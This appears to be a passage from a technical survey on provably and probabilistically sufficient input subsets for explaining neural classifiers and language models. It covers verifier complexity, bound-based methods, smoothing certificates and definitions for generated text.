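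Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, because such a problem has only the "there is" part. Here, checking a proposed set of four words means ruling out every counterexample, which is itself a hard problem. Under standard assumptions, even a program with instant answers from a perfect verifier would need more than a polynomial number of calls in the worst case, while deletion needs only one call per feature.

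Approximation doesn't help in the worst case either. Bassan and colleagues show that it is just as hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above zero. For an input of 512 tokens, the square root of n is about 23, so even a very weak guarantee is hard to obtain.

The theorem is about ReLU networks, and I know of no reason to expect transformers to be easier.

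When the allowed changes are lists of substitutes, the problem is no higher in the complexity hierarchy, because one run of the model determines the predicted class of any given text. These are also worst-case results, and La Malfa and colleagues found smallest subsets for short texts and small networks, though some searches took more than an hour.

### Merging units into a smaller network

One can also make each verifier call faster instead of making fewer calls. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* does this by merging similar units, a method it also tests on medical queries. A proof for the reduced network still holds for the original.

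If two units' outputs stay within [0.97, 1] and [0.98, 1] for every allowed change, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1, their joint contribution lies between 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94 and 2 × 1 − 0.98 = 1.02. The method deletes both units and adds the range [0.94, 1.02] to the next layer instead. The reduced network therefore outputs a range of scores for each class, and the proof succeeds if the predicted class's lowest score exceeds every other class's highest score.

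The search goes through the features in the same order as the deletion algorithm:

1. Reduce the network to 10% of its units and try to free the next feature.
2. If the proof succeeds, the feature stays free.
3. If it fails, run the counterexample through the original network. If the class really changes, the feature joins the subset.
4. If the class doesn't change, the reduction was too coarse. Restore another 10% of the units and try again.

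If the verifier can settle every question about the full network, the result is the same minimal subset that plain deletion finds. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 units, and the other two networks had two convolutional layers each. Pixels could change by 1% for digits and signs and by 0.1% for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

| Images | Plain deletion: seconds | With merging: seconds | Time limit: seconds | Plain: pixels kept at the limit | Merging: pixels kept at the limit |
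|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

The subsets differ in size only because the search with merging gets further before time runs out. For traffic signs, an average call took 1.9 seconds on the network reduced to 10% and 15.7 seconds on the one reduced to 90%.

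The method covers networks in which each non-linear unit acts on a single number. This excludes attention, because softmax acts on all the scores at once and the scores are themselves products. One could still merge units in the feed-forward networks between the attention layers. BERT base has 12 layers with 3,072 of these units per layer at each position, or about 19 million in total for a text of 512 tokens.

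This probably would not help much. Merging saves time by making the ranges wider, and wide ranges do the most damage in attention. Merging also works best on units that hardly vary, and GPT-2 may have few of these because Ataei's results suggest it is so sensitive.

### Freeing many features with one bound

Features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together, as "great" and "superb" show in the toy review. *FAME* avoids this problem by using the verifier's bounds instead of its yes-or-no answers.

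Bound propagation produces a linear function that limits how far each rival class can get ahead of the predicted one. For rival i, let bᵢ be the value of this function at the original input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it. A set A of features can be freed together if, for every rival i,

bᵢ + (sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A) ≤ 0.

The toy review has only one rival class. The margin is 4, so b = −4. Changing "great" or "superb" can lower the margin by 3 points each, while changing "plot" or "acting" has no effect on it. Any set of words whose possible reductions add up to less than 4 can be freed, so "great", "plot" and "acting" can be freed together, which leaves {superb}.

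Choosing the largest such set is a knapsack problem with one budget for each rival class. This is NP-hard when there are several rivals, so *FAME* uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the feature that uses the smallest share of its tightest budget. In a single round, the greedy rule was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver, and its subsets had on average fewer than nine more features than the solver's.

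The bounds are tighter if fewer features can change at once. *FAME* therefore computes them for inputs in which at most m of the remaining features differ from the original, frees a batch of at most m features, and repeats with new bounds. It then tests the leftover features individually. The table compares it with VeriX+ on four networks with 20 ReLUs each, using changes of 5% for digits and 1% for signs.

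| Network | VeriX+: features kept | VeriX+: seconds | *FAME*: features kept | *FAME*: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

*FAME* is faster on all four networks and keeps fewer features on three, but its subsets are minimal only relative to its own bounds. When VeriX+ continued from the subset for the convolutional digit network, it removed about nine more features, which raised the total time to 34 seconds.

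The larger test used a ResNet with two residual blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of about 0.8% per pixel. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds with tighter bounds freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which is puzzling because the final step can only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different sets of images. By either figure, more than half of the pixels stay in the explanation on average.

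This speed-up seems to suit transformers better than the other, since it needs only linear bounds, which transformer verifiers already compute. It could also handle lists of substitutes fairly well. Because the bound is linear in each word's vector, a program could look up the worst substitute at each position instead of taking the worst point in a box, though the bound would still have to hold over a continuous region. The experiments cover only images, so they don't show how many words the method would free.

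### How loose bounds fill the explanation with unneeded words

If the bounds are so poor that bᵢ is above zero for at least one rival, the condition for freeing a batch fails even for the empty set, and the method can't free anything.

A simple model shows how this affects longer texts. Suppose that three words decide the class and the rest have no effect at all. The true margin is then 4 however many of the other words change. Suppose also that the verifier's error grows with the square of the number of free words m, as it would if every free word widened the ranges that attention multiplies. If the error is 0.04m², the verifier's lower bound on the margin is

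4 − 0.04m².

This is positive for up to nine free words and reaches zero at ten, so deletion frees nine words and keeps the rest, whatever the length of the text.

| Words in the text | Words that matter | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 3 | 91 |
| 512 | 3 | 503 |

The subset of 503 words is provably sufficient, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. A faster verifier with the same bounds would return the same 503 words sooner. Shortening the explanation requires tighter bounds or a model with a larger margin.

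The figures in this model are invented, but the ResNet's 5.5 freed pixels show the same effect in a real network. De Palma and colleagues report the pixels that have a counterexample separately from those that the verifier couldn't settle, and doing the same for words would be especially important in text.

### Training BERT to name its own subset

Another approach changes the model so that explanations are easier to obtain. In sufficient subset training, Bassan and colleagues give the model a second output, which assigns each token a number between 0 and 1. The tokens that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the model processes each text twice, once in full and once with every token outside the subset replaced. The training objective adds penalties for wrong predictions, for predictions that change on the second pass, and for large subsets.

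They applied this to BERT base on film reviews (IMDB) and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One version replaced the left-out tokens with the mask token and the other with random tokens. For comparison, they ran Anchors and SIS, an earlier method that searches for a small sufficient set, on an ordinary BERT. The table shows the average share of the text that each method kept and how often the prediction stayed the same when masks or random tokens replaced the rest.

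| Method | IMDB: text kept | IMDB: survives masks | IMDB: survives random tokens | SNLI: text kept | SNLI: survives masks | SNLI: survives random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Trained with masks | 29.0% | 98.1% | not reported | 39.0% | 95.9% | not reported |
| Trained with random tokens | 49.7% | not reported | 95.7% | 53.7% | not reported | 95.4% |

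The trained models produce a subset in about a millisecond, while these two search methods take 15 to 95 seconds. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks, and training took about twice as much computation. On film reviews with masks, SIS does almost as well with a smaller subset, so the main gain there is speed. On sentence pairs, the trained subsets are far more reliable but three to four times as large as those from SIS.

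None of these subsets has been proven sufficient. A survival rate of 98.1% means that about one subset in fifty fails even when the only test is a single text full of masks. The rate for random tokens does not establish what happens under the worst replacement. For images, Bassan and colleagues also trained models against adversarial attacks on the left-out pixels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the prediction then survived in only 81% of cases, and surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof.

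Another reason for caution is that the same network chooses the subset and reads the masked text, so it could learn to use the pattern of masks as a signal. For instance, it might keep certain positions in negative reviews and others in positive ones, and the subset would then pass the test even if its words expressed no opinion. Bassan and colleagues don't report that this happened. In their example of a negative review, the kept words include "Don't" and "off", which make sense, but also "found this", which could appear in any review.

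A trained subset could still let proofs use much less computation. A verifier would need only one call to check whether the proposed subset is sufficient, rather than testing every token. A successful call would prove that the subset is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. On film reviews, about 71% of the text would be free to vary in that call, so it would need much tighter bounds than current transformer verifiers have shown.

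### Models that add up their features

*FAME* puts a pessimistic linear bound in place of the network, which amounts to adding up a separate cost for each feature. In a neural additive model, the network really is such a sum:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that reads only one feature and β is a constant. The toy review classifier is an additive model too, with a table of word scores in place of the small networks.

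For these models, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives a fast way to find a smallest sufficient subset. A verifier first bounds how far each feature could lower the total on its own, just tightly enough to rank the features. The method then frees features in order, starting with the one that could lower the total least, and stops when freeing another could change the class. No other choice could free more features, because any other set of the same size could lower the total by at least as much. In the review, this again frees three words and leaves one fixed.

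Because the features are ordered, the method can find the cut-off by binary search. For 512 features, this takes about nine calls on the full model, plus the calls on the small networks, which can run in parallel. The experiments used three tabular datasets and compared the method with deletion in order of sensitivity.

| Data | Smallest subset: features | Smallest subset: seconds | Deletion: features | Deletion: seconds |
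|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.3 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 | 3.8 | 408 |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 | 318 | 9.5 | 250 |

Verification matters even for models this simple. When the experimenters replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the resulting subsets were provably sufficient for the credit data and 25% for the loan data. The samples had missed narrow dips in the small networks' outputs.

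But features can't interact in an additive model, which is a severe restriction for text. Suppose the model should classify "not bad" and "very good" as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. The scores of the two positive phrases must add up to more than zero, and those of the two negative phrases to less than zero. But both sums contain the same four word scores (and the same constant, twice), so they are equal, and no additive model can classify all four phrases correctly.

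### What a few interactions cost

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, asked how much features can interact before the fast method stops working. They studied sums whose terms can each depend on several features, such as "not" and "bad" together. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient subset is Σ₂ᴾ-hard again even if each term depends on at most a fixed number of features. In the worst case, finding one for such a model is as hard as for a general neural network.

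They also found two ways around this result. One is to require a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if different terms use different values for the same free feature. In their example, two terms share a free feature that can be 0 or 1. The terms contribute −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the class doesn't change. The stronger guarantee must also cover the case where the first term uses 0 and the second uses 1, which gives a total of −4. The method would therefore have to fix the shared feature, even though changing that feature can't change the class. A subset that meets this guarantee is always sufficient, but it can be larger than necessary.

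The other way is to keep the interactions in small, separate groups. The method treats each group as a single unit and finds a sufficient subset of the smallest possible size. On each of nine tabular datasets, with terms of at most two features, these subsets were smaller on average than those found by deletion. For home-equity loans, they contained 21% of the features and took 12 minutes to find, compared with 55% to 62% and about 50 minutes for deletion.

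Transformers don't have this structure, because attention lets every token interact with every other. A much simpler classifier that scores only pairs of neighbouring words doesn't have it either, because the overlapping pairs link the whole text into a single group. Such a classifier could handle "not bad", but only the stronger guarantee would be practical for it.

### Rebuilding part of a language model

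Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, takes a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and replaces the parts that make it hard to verify. Sparsemax replaces softmax, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function. Both replacements are piecewise linear. Somani also removes all 25 layer normalisations by gradually turning them into fixed linear maps during further training.

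The products of queries and keys remained. Somani removed them only from the part of the model to be verified, by replacing an attention head with a short program that selects positions based on the tokens and their locations. Somani kept the head's value and output matrices and retrained them while freezing the rest of the model.

The verified task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The part of the model that performs it, called a circuit, runs from the embeddings through the small network in the first layer and the program head to the output scores. A solver proved four properties of this circuit for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

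- It chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Its choice doesn't depend on content that is irrelevant to the task.
- Each of its three links is necessary for at least some prompts.
- Its choice stays the same if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

The whole check took 67 seconds. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to show that it agrees with the reference program. The proof adds most for the last property, which covers infinitely many vectors. That property is also easy to check, because only a linear map lies between the final vector and the scores.

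The changes raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 25.6 on ordinary web text, about 11% higher than that of a standard model trained the same way. Most of the increase came from the new attention and activation functions and the final retraining, and very little from removing layer normalisation.

These proofs don't identify a sufficient subset of tokens, though the second property comes close. Within the 1,280 prompts, the opening quotation mark determines the circuit's choice regardless of the irrelevant content. The guarantee doesn't extend to other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The model also has other ways of doing the task besides the circuit. Before the retraining, the full model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with the program head and one other head switched off.

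It is unclear how far the approach extends beyond this task. Choosing the right closing bracket is almost the same problem, but the only circuit that was correct on every test prompt used all 144 attention heads. Somani has not yet built a verified version for brackets.

### What exists for pretrained transformers

None of these methods has produced a provably minimal token subset for a pretrained transformer classifier. The speed-ups that come with proofs have been tested on image networks, and the additive models have been tested on tabular data. The subsets for BERT are learned, and the proofs for the GPT-2-sized model apply to a rebuilt circuit. Refaeli and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, list provable explanations for decision trees, tree ensembles, linear and monotonic models, and neural networks in general, but don't mention transformers. This is only weak evidence that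 no such result exists, since a short review could easily omit one.

A provably sufficient subset is easier to find if it doesn't have to be minimal, and finding one looks achievable with existing verifiers for a small sentiment transformer and a short sentence. The proofs by Liu and colleagues already let one word vary. Researchers still need to measure how many more words can vary before the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove the prediction.

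## What can sampling guarantee where proof is out of reach?

Verifiers quickly lose precision as more words in a text are allowed to vary, but running a transformer on a few hundred altered texts usually takes only seconds. Such a sample can show, with a stated confidence, that the class rarely changes, though it can't prove that the class never changes.

The relaxed claim keeps the words in S, draws the other words at random from their allowed replacements, and requires that

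the probability that f(x) = f(v), given xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, is at least T.

This probability is the precision that Ribeiro and colleagues defined for Anchors. A set that reaches the threshold T is a probabilistic sufficient subset, and for finite lists of replacements, T = 1 gives the original definition. The claim must also specify a distribution. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely, so the probability is the share of combinations that keep the class. In one of their decision trees, fixing two of the three features guarantees the prediction. Fixing only one of those two preserves it in 15 of 16 combinations, so that feature is enough for T = 0.93.

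Explanations can become much shorter. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) tested random forests, which classify by a majority vote of many decision trees, with T = 0.95. The average explanation shrank from 12.3 features to 3.2 on a data set of German credit applicants, but only from 6.8 to 6.4 on a data set built around parity, where changing any relevant feature flips the class.

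### Adding a word can lower the probability

Suppose a classifier labels the two-word review "not bad" as positive. The word "not" can stay or become "very", "really" or "so", and "bad" can stay or become "good", "great" or "superb". The classifier labels all 16 combinations sensibly. For example, it labels "very good" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative.

| Words fixed | Positive texts | Share |
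|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| "not" | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| "bad" | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Both | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Fixing one word lowers the probability from 62.5% to 25%, so probabilistic sufficiency isn't monotone. With T = 0.6, the empty set is sufficient, but the deletion algorithm doesn't find it. The algorithm starts from {not, bad} and keeps both words, because freeing either one alone gives a probability of 25%.

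Izza and colleagues call a set locally minimal if no single feature can be removed from it. In "not bad", the set of both words is locally minimal but not minimal. A single pass doesn't ensure even local minimality, because removing one feature can make it possible to remove another that the algorithm has already kept. Repeating the pass until nothing changes fixes this. The problem seems to be rare in practice, at least for simple models. In earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of the sets the algorithm returned were truly minimal.

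Without monotonicity, the worst case is harder to compute. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a minimal probabilistic subset is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which the strict version takes only polynomial time. They also prove that monotonicity returns if the probability is averaged over all texts, to explain the classifier as a whole instead of its prediction for a single text. In the example, the average rises from 53% with no position fixed to 62.5% with one and 100% with both. But this method finds positions that matter across all inputs, which makes sense for the columns of a loan application but much less for text, where the third word of one review has nothing to do with the third word of another.

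### How many samples are enough

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the stability certification algorithm, a sampling procedure that works with any classifier. It starts from an existing explanation, such as the quarter of the tokens with the highest LIME scores. The model classifies the text with only those tokens visible. The algorithm then estimates the stability rate at radius r, which is the probability that this class stays the same when up to r of the hidden tokens are also revealed.

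1. Pick a number of tokens to reveal, from 0 to r, with a probability proportional to the number of sets of that size.
2. Pick that many hidden tokens at random, reveal them and run the model.
3. Repeat this N times and report the share of runs that gave the same class.

Most samples reveal close to r tokens, because there are more large sets than small ones. With 15 hidden tokens and r = 3, 455 of the 576 possible sets contain three tokens.

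Two formulas give the number of runs. Let ε be the tolerated error and δ the accepted risk that the result is wrong, so that δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. To estimate the rate to within ε, the algorithm needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 this is ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 runs are enough.

The other formula applies when the class never changes in the sample. If more than a share ε of the possible sets changed the class, N runs would all miss them with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is at most δ when

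N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε = 0.01, we need at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1 runs without a failure, so 299 are enough.

In both formulas, the number of runs depends only on how strong a claim one wants, not on the length of the text, the number of possible changes or the size of the network. This is why sampling is feasible for large models.

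| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| The rate is within 0.1 of the estimate | 185 |
| The rate is within 0.01 of the estimate | 18,445 |
| At most 1% fail (no failures seen) | 299 |
| At most 0.1% fail (no failures seen) | 2,995 |
| At most one in a million fails (no failures seen) | About 3 million |

Jin and colleagues say the second formula certifies "hard stability", which they define as no change of class. But the theorem only limits the share of failures, which is a weaker guarantee. In their experiments they used 150 runs, enough to estimate that share to within 0.1 at 90% confidence.

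The confidence level applies to a single check. The deletion algorithm makes one check per feature, so Izza and colleagues divide δ by the number of features to limit the risk that at least one check is wrong. For a text of 512 tokens and ε = 0.1, this raises the number of runs per token from 185 to 497, or about 254,000 runs in total. A computer that classified a thousand texts per second would take just over four minutes.

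### Revealing words is not replacing them

The language tests used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 10,653 tweets from six tasks, such as detecting irony or offensive language. Jin and colleagues compared explanations from LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods and a random choice of tokens. LIME and SHAP were clearly the most stable on images. The stability rate gives little help in choosing a method for tweets, because the methods were harder to tell apart there.

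The stability rate can still distinguish two explanations that look alike. DebugML's blog post *soft stability* shows LIME and SHAP explanations of the same photograph that mark similar regions, but their stability rates at radius 2 are 0.37 and 0.76.

The procedure hides or reveals words of the original text but never replaces them. If the explanation of "great plot superb acting" is {great}, the test will reveal "superb", which only supports the prediction. It will never include "great plot terrible acting". A high stability rate is therefore not evidence that the subset is sufficient when the other words can change. The test can, however, detect a selection that leaves out an important qualification. If an explanation of "not bad" contains only "bad", revealing "not" will probably flip the class.

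The stability rate also compares each result with the class the model gives to the explanation alone, which may differ from its class for the full text. Checking that the two classes agree requires a separate run.

The same formulas work for replacements. Each sample keeps the words in S and replaces every other word with a randomly drawn substitute. The fraction of samples that the model assigns to the same class as the full text directly estimates the probability in the definition of a probabilistic sufficient subset.

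### Averaging the model over random masks

Smoothing can give a guarantee for every change within a certain limit, but it replaces the model with a new classifier that runs the original on many randomly altered copies of the input and averages the results.

In multiplicative smoothing, which Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) introduced in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, each copy keeps any given token with probability λ and hides it otherwise. Revealing one more token can only affect the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. The average probability of any class can therefore move by at most λ per token. In the worst case, the leading class loses λ and its closest rival gains λ, so the prediction holds for up to

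(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

additional tokens, where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the two classes. If they are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ is 1/8, the result is 2.8, so any two further tokens can become visible without changing the class. The same formula covers hiding tokens that were visible.

Xue and colleagues coordinate the random masks so that only 64 are possible, while each token still has probability λ of staying visible. Running the model on all 64 gives the exact average, so the result is a proof rather than an estimate.

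The guarantee covers only small changes, however. The gap between the two classes is at most 1, so λ = 1/8 can never cover more than four tokens. Suppose an explanation keeps 5 words of a 20-word text, and we want the class to stay the same whichever of the other 15 are visible. Xue and colleagues show that covering eight additions to the explanation and eight removals from the full text is enough. That requires λ ≤ 1/16, which means the underlying model receives on average at most 1.25 of the 20 words at a time.

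Seeing so few words limits what a model can do. Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing multiplies the joint effect of t words by λᵗ. At λ = 1/8, it shrinks the effect of a single word to 1/8 and the joint effect of a pair such as "not bad" to 1/64. Strong smoothing pushes the classifier towards an additive model, which can't handle negation. In the experiments, accuracy fell as λ decreased. RoBERTa, which Xue and colleagues had fine-tuned on partly hidden tweets, handled smoothing better than an older type of image network, perhaps because transformers like it are first trained on masked text.

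The formula gives almost no guarantee when smoothing is mild, with λ of at least a half. But Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing generally raised the sampled stability rate with little loss of accuracy, and that RoBERTa benefited more than an image transformer.

### Smoothing over changes to the words

Zhang and colleagues' method covers actual edits to a text. For substitution, it replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms, favouring closer ones. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups, and for deletion, it drops each word with a probability of 30% to 70%. For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds random noise to the embeddings. They trained BERT on texts altered in these ways, then ran it on 100,000 random variants of each test review to reach a confidence of at least 99.9%. The table gives the share of 500 film reviews (IMDB) that the smoothed classifier both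 labelled correctly and certified. Ordinary BERT had an accuracy of 91.5%.

| Type of change | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 89.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Reordering | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| Insertion | 90.8% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| Deletion | 91.4% | 90.2% | 89.2% |

Stronger noise can protect against larger changes but lowers accuracy, especially for substitution, the change that matters most for sufficient subsets. The percentages alone don't show how large a change each certificate allows.

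This trade-off is reasonable for defending against attackers, because whoever runs the classifier can deploy the smoothed version, and the guarantee then applies to the system people use. It is much worse for explanation, where the aim is to understand an existing model. One could keep the words in S fixed and add noise only to the rest, but the resulting subset would explain the smoothed model rather than the original. Averaging over many versions of the free words also makes the prediction depend less on them, so the subset may well be smaller than the one the original model needs.

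### Larger models

Smoothing doesn't need access to a model's internals, so in principle it works for the largest language models. However, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input, which is impractical for large models that generate text about images. The paper studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer runs.

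*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for language models used as classifiers. A language model first ranks the words of the input, and the method discards the least informative ones. It then creates variants by replacing random words with synonyms from a dictionary, groups the variants by meaning, and keeps only the largest group. The answer is the majority vote over that group. Wang and colleagues report that the method certifies larger changes with less computation than earlier methods, on tasks that include mathematical word problems.

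The certificate requires the leading class to be ahead of every other by more than 2γΔ. Here Δ is the probability that a variant retains at least one changed word, and γ, between 0 and 1, represents how well the replacement step preserves meaning. For a 20-word text with two changed words and variants that retain five words, Δ is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. If γ = 1, the leading class must be ahead by about 90 percentage points, and a smaller γ makes certification easier.

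This makes the guarantee harder to interpret than one based on masks. A mask hides the attacker's word, but a synonym preserves its meaning in the variant. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the value of γ. It also applies to the shortened text, so it doesn't show that the discarded words were irrelevant to the model's answer on the full text.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose five words of a text are free to change and each has 16 options, including the original, which gives 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible texts. If exactly one of them changes the class, 299 random samples will find it with a probability of about 0.03%. The samples will almost certainly contain no failures, and we would correctly conclude from them that at most 1% of the texts fail, even though the subset of fixed words isn't sufficient.

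Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find that one text. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 3.1 million random draws, three times as many runs as checking every text once. At a thousand texts per second, the full check takes about 17 minutes and amounts to a proof. With 20 free words, a full check is infeasible, and a failure rate of 1% would mean that about 10²² texts change the class.

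Uniform sampling also tends to miss the texts closest to the original. With 16 options per position, a random draw changes nearly every free word. Only 75 of the 1,048,576 texts differ from the original in exactly one word, and 299 samples have about a 2% chance of including any of them. A reader would probably try these changes first. Running the model on all 75 separately takes very little compute, and adding every two-word change brings the total to 2,325 runs. One could also add La Malfa and colleagues' search for sparse attacks.

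### When a rare failure matters

Anchors is meant to help people predict what a model will usually do. For that purpose, a failure rate below 1% hardly matters as long as the sampled texts resemble the ones the model will encounter. A strict proof may even be less useful, because one clumsy combination of synonyms can force an extra word into the explanation.

A rare failure matters a great deal if an attacker can choose the free words, because the attacker needs only one text that works and won't pick it at random. It also matters if the explanation is supposed to show that something has no effect on the model's output, because a single counterexample refutes that claim.

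Failures can also be rare overall but concentrated on one group of inputs. Suppose the only free word is a film director's name, with 16 possible names, and the class changes for just one of them. The failure rate is 6.25%, so the explanation passes a threshold of T = 0.9 without including the name, although the decision counts as biased under La Malfa and colleagues' definition. A sample of 299 would contain about 19 failures, all with the same name. The overall rate doesn't show this pattern, so a sampled explanation should include the failing texts as well as the percentage.

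## What would a sufficient subset mean for generated text?

A text classifier returns one class, so it is clear what a sufficient subset has to preserve. A text generator returns a probability for every possible response. It computes the probability of a response y to a prompt x one token at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

With greedy decoding, the generator always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gives the same response. With sampling, it draws each token at random according to the model's next-token probabilities, so the same prompt can give different responses. A definition of a sufficient subset of a prompt therefore has to specify what about the output must stay the same.

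### Four possible definitions

Write v for the original prompt and S for a set of its words. S is sufficient if one of the following conditions holds for every allowed prompt x that agrees with v on S:

- **Next token:** the most likely first token after x is the same as after v.
- **Whole output:** greedy decoding gives the same response to x as to v.
- **Probability of a given output:** p(y | x) ≥ c, where y is the original response and c is a chosen threshold.
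- **Property:** P(x) ≥ τ, where P(x) is the total probability of all responses to x that pass a fixed test, and τ is a chosen threshold.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the prompt "Translate to French: The dog is black", which the model answers with "Le chien est noir". Suppose the model translates perfectly, "Translate to" stays fixed, and each other word has one allowed replacement: "Spanish" for "French", "This" for "The", "cow" for "dog", "was" for "is" and "white" for "black". Suppose also that for "This dog is black" the model prefers "Ce chien est noir" but still gives the original answer a probability of 0.3.

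| What must stay the same | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|
| The first token, "Le" | French, The, dog |
| The whole greedy output | French, The, dog, is, black |
| A probability of at least 0.25 for "Le chien est noir" | French, dog, is, black |
| A probability of at least 0.9 that the response is in French | French |

"Dog" matters for the first token because replacing it with "cow", which is feminine in French, would change "Le" to "La". "Black" doesn't matter until the last token.

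All four definitions are monotone, so the deletion algorithm works for each, provided a verifier can check the condition. Under the property definition, however, even the whole prompt is insufficient if it falls below τ.

The whole-output condition amounts to one classification problem per output token, with the vocabulary as the classes. Greedy decoding reproduces y if and only if, at every step i, yᵢ is still the most likely token after x and the original tokens y₁ … yᵢ₋₁. The same S has to be sufficient at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, the verifier has to show that about five million margins stay positive. A near-tie between "big" and "large" anywhere in the response can force extra words into S, so for long responses S will often include most of the prompt.

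Checking only some of the generation steps is not enough. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that a guarantee for a single later token assumes that every earlier token is unchanged, and fails if any of them can change. The paper's guarantees concern changes to a model's training data, but the same reasoning applies to changes in the prompt.

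They also distinguish stability, which means that no token of the response changes, from validity, which means that the response stays out of a set of harmful ones. In their example of advice on cleaning a kitchen, beginning with "To" instead of "You" makes no difference, but recommending mixing bleach with ammonia instead of water is dangerous. For explanations, too, a property of the response is usually closer to what a person wants to know than its exact tokens are. A guarantee about a property depends on the accuracy of the test that decides whether a response has it.

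### Generated tokens are also inputs

After the model writes "Le chien est", those three tokens are part of the input it uses to predict "noir". A subset that explains "noir" could therefore include them, but whether it should depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

Nguyen studies this problem for attribution methods, which give each token a score instead of a guarantee, and argues that these scores have no definite meaning until five choices are made: which number is being explained, which output that number belongs to, what stays fixed, how the model generates text, and which features may receive a score. The same choices arise for sufficient subsets. If the generated tokens count as features, they may well be in the subset for "noir", because they indicate that a masculine French adjective should come next. If they stay fixed and only the prompt can vary, {black} may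 be sufficient.

Keeping the earlier output tokens fixed while the prompt varies creates odd inputs, such as a request to translate "This cow was black" into Spanish, followed by "Le chien est". The explanation for the single token "noir" then depends partly on how the model handles a mismatch it would never have produced. This doesn't matter when the verifier checks the whole output, because a prompt that changes an earlier token already fails the check at that token.

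Tokens the model has already generated can receive a large share of the attribution score. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a small open language model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. This method scores tokens by following how the output changes as their embeddings move from zero to their actual values. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%, and formatting tokens 36%. When Nguyen kept the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

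Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading scores assigned to generated tokens as if they explained the prompt's influence. Suppose a model summarises a report and invents a date. The scores for the date may fall mostly on the words just before it in the summary, and a reader may conclude that the report did not influence the date. But the scores show only what helped the model predict the next token. A passage in the report may still have led the model to write those earlier words. Readers could misread a sufficient subset made up of generated tokens in the same way.

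Another choice is how to test a changed prompt. One can compute the probability of the original response after the new prompt, or let the model write a new response. Nguyen treats these as separate questions, which correspond to the third and second rows of the table above, respectively.

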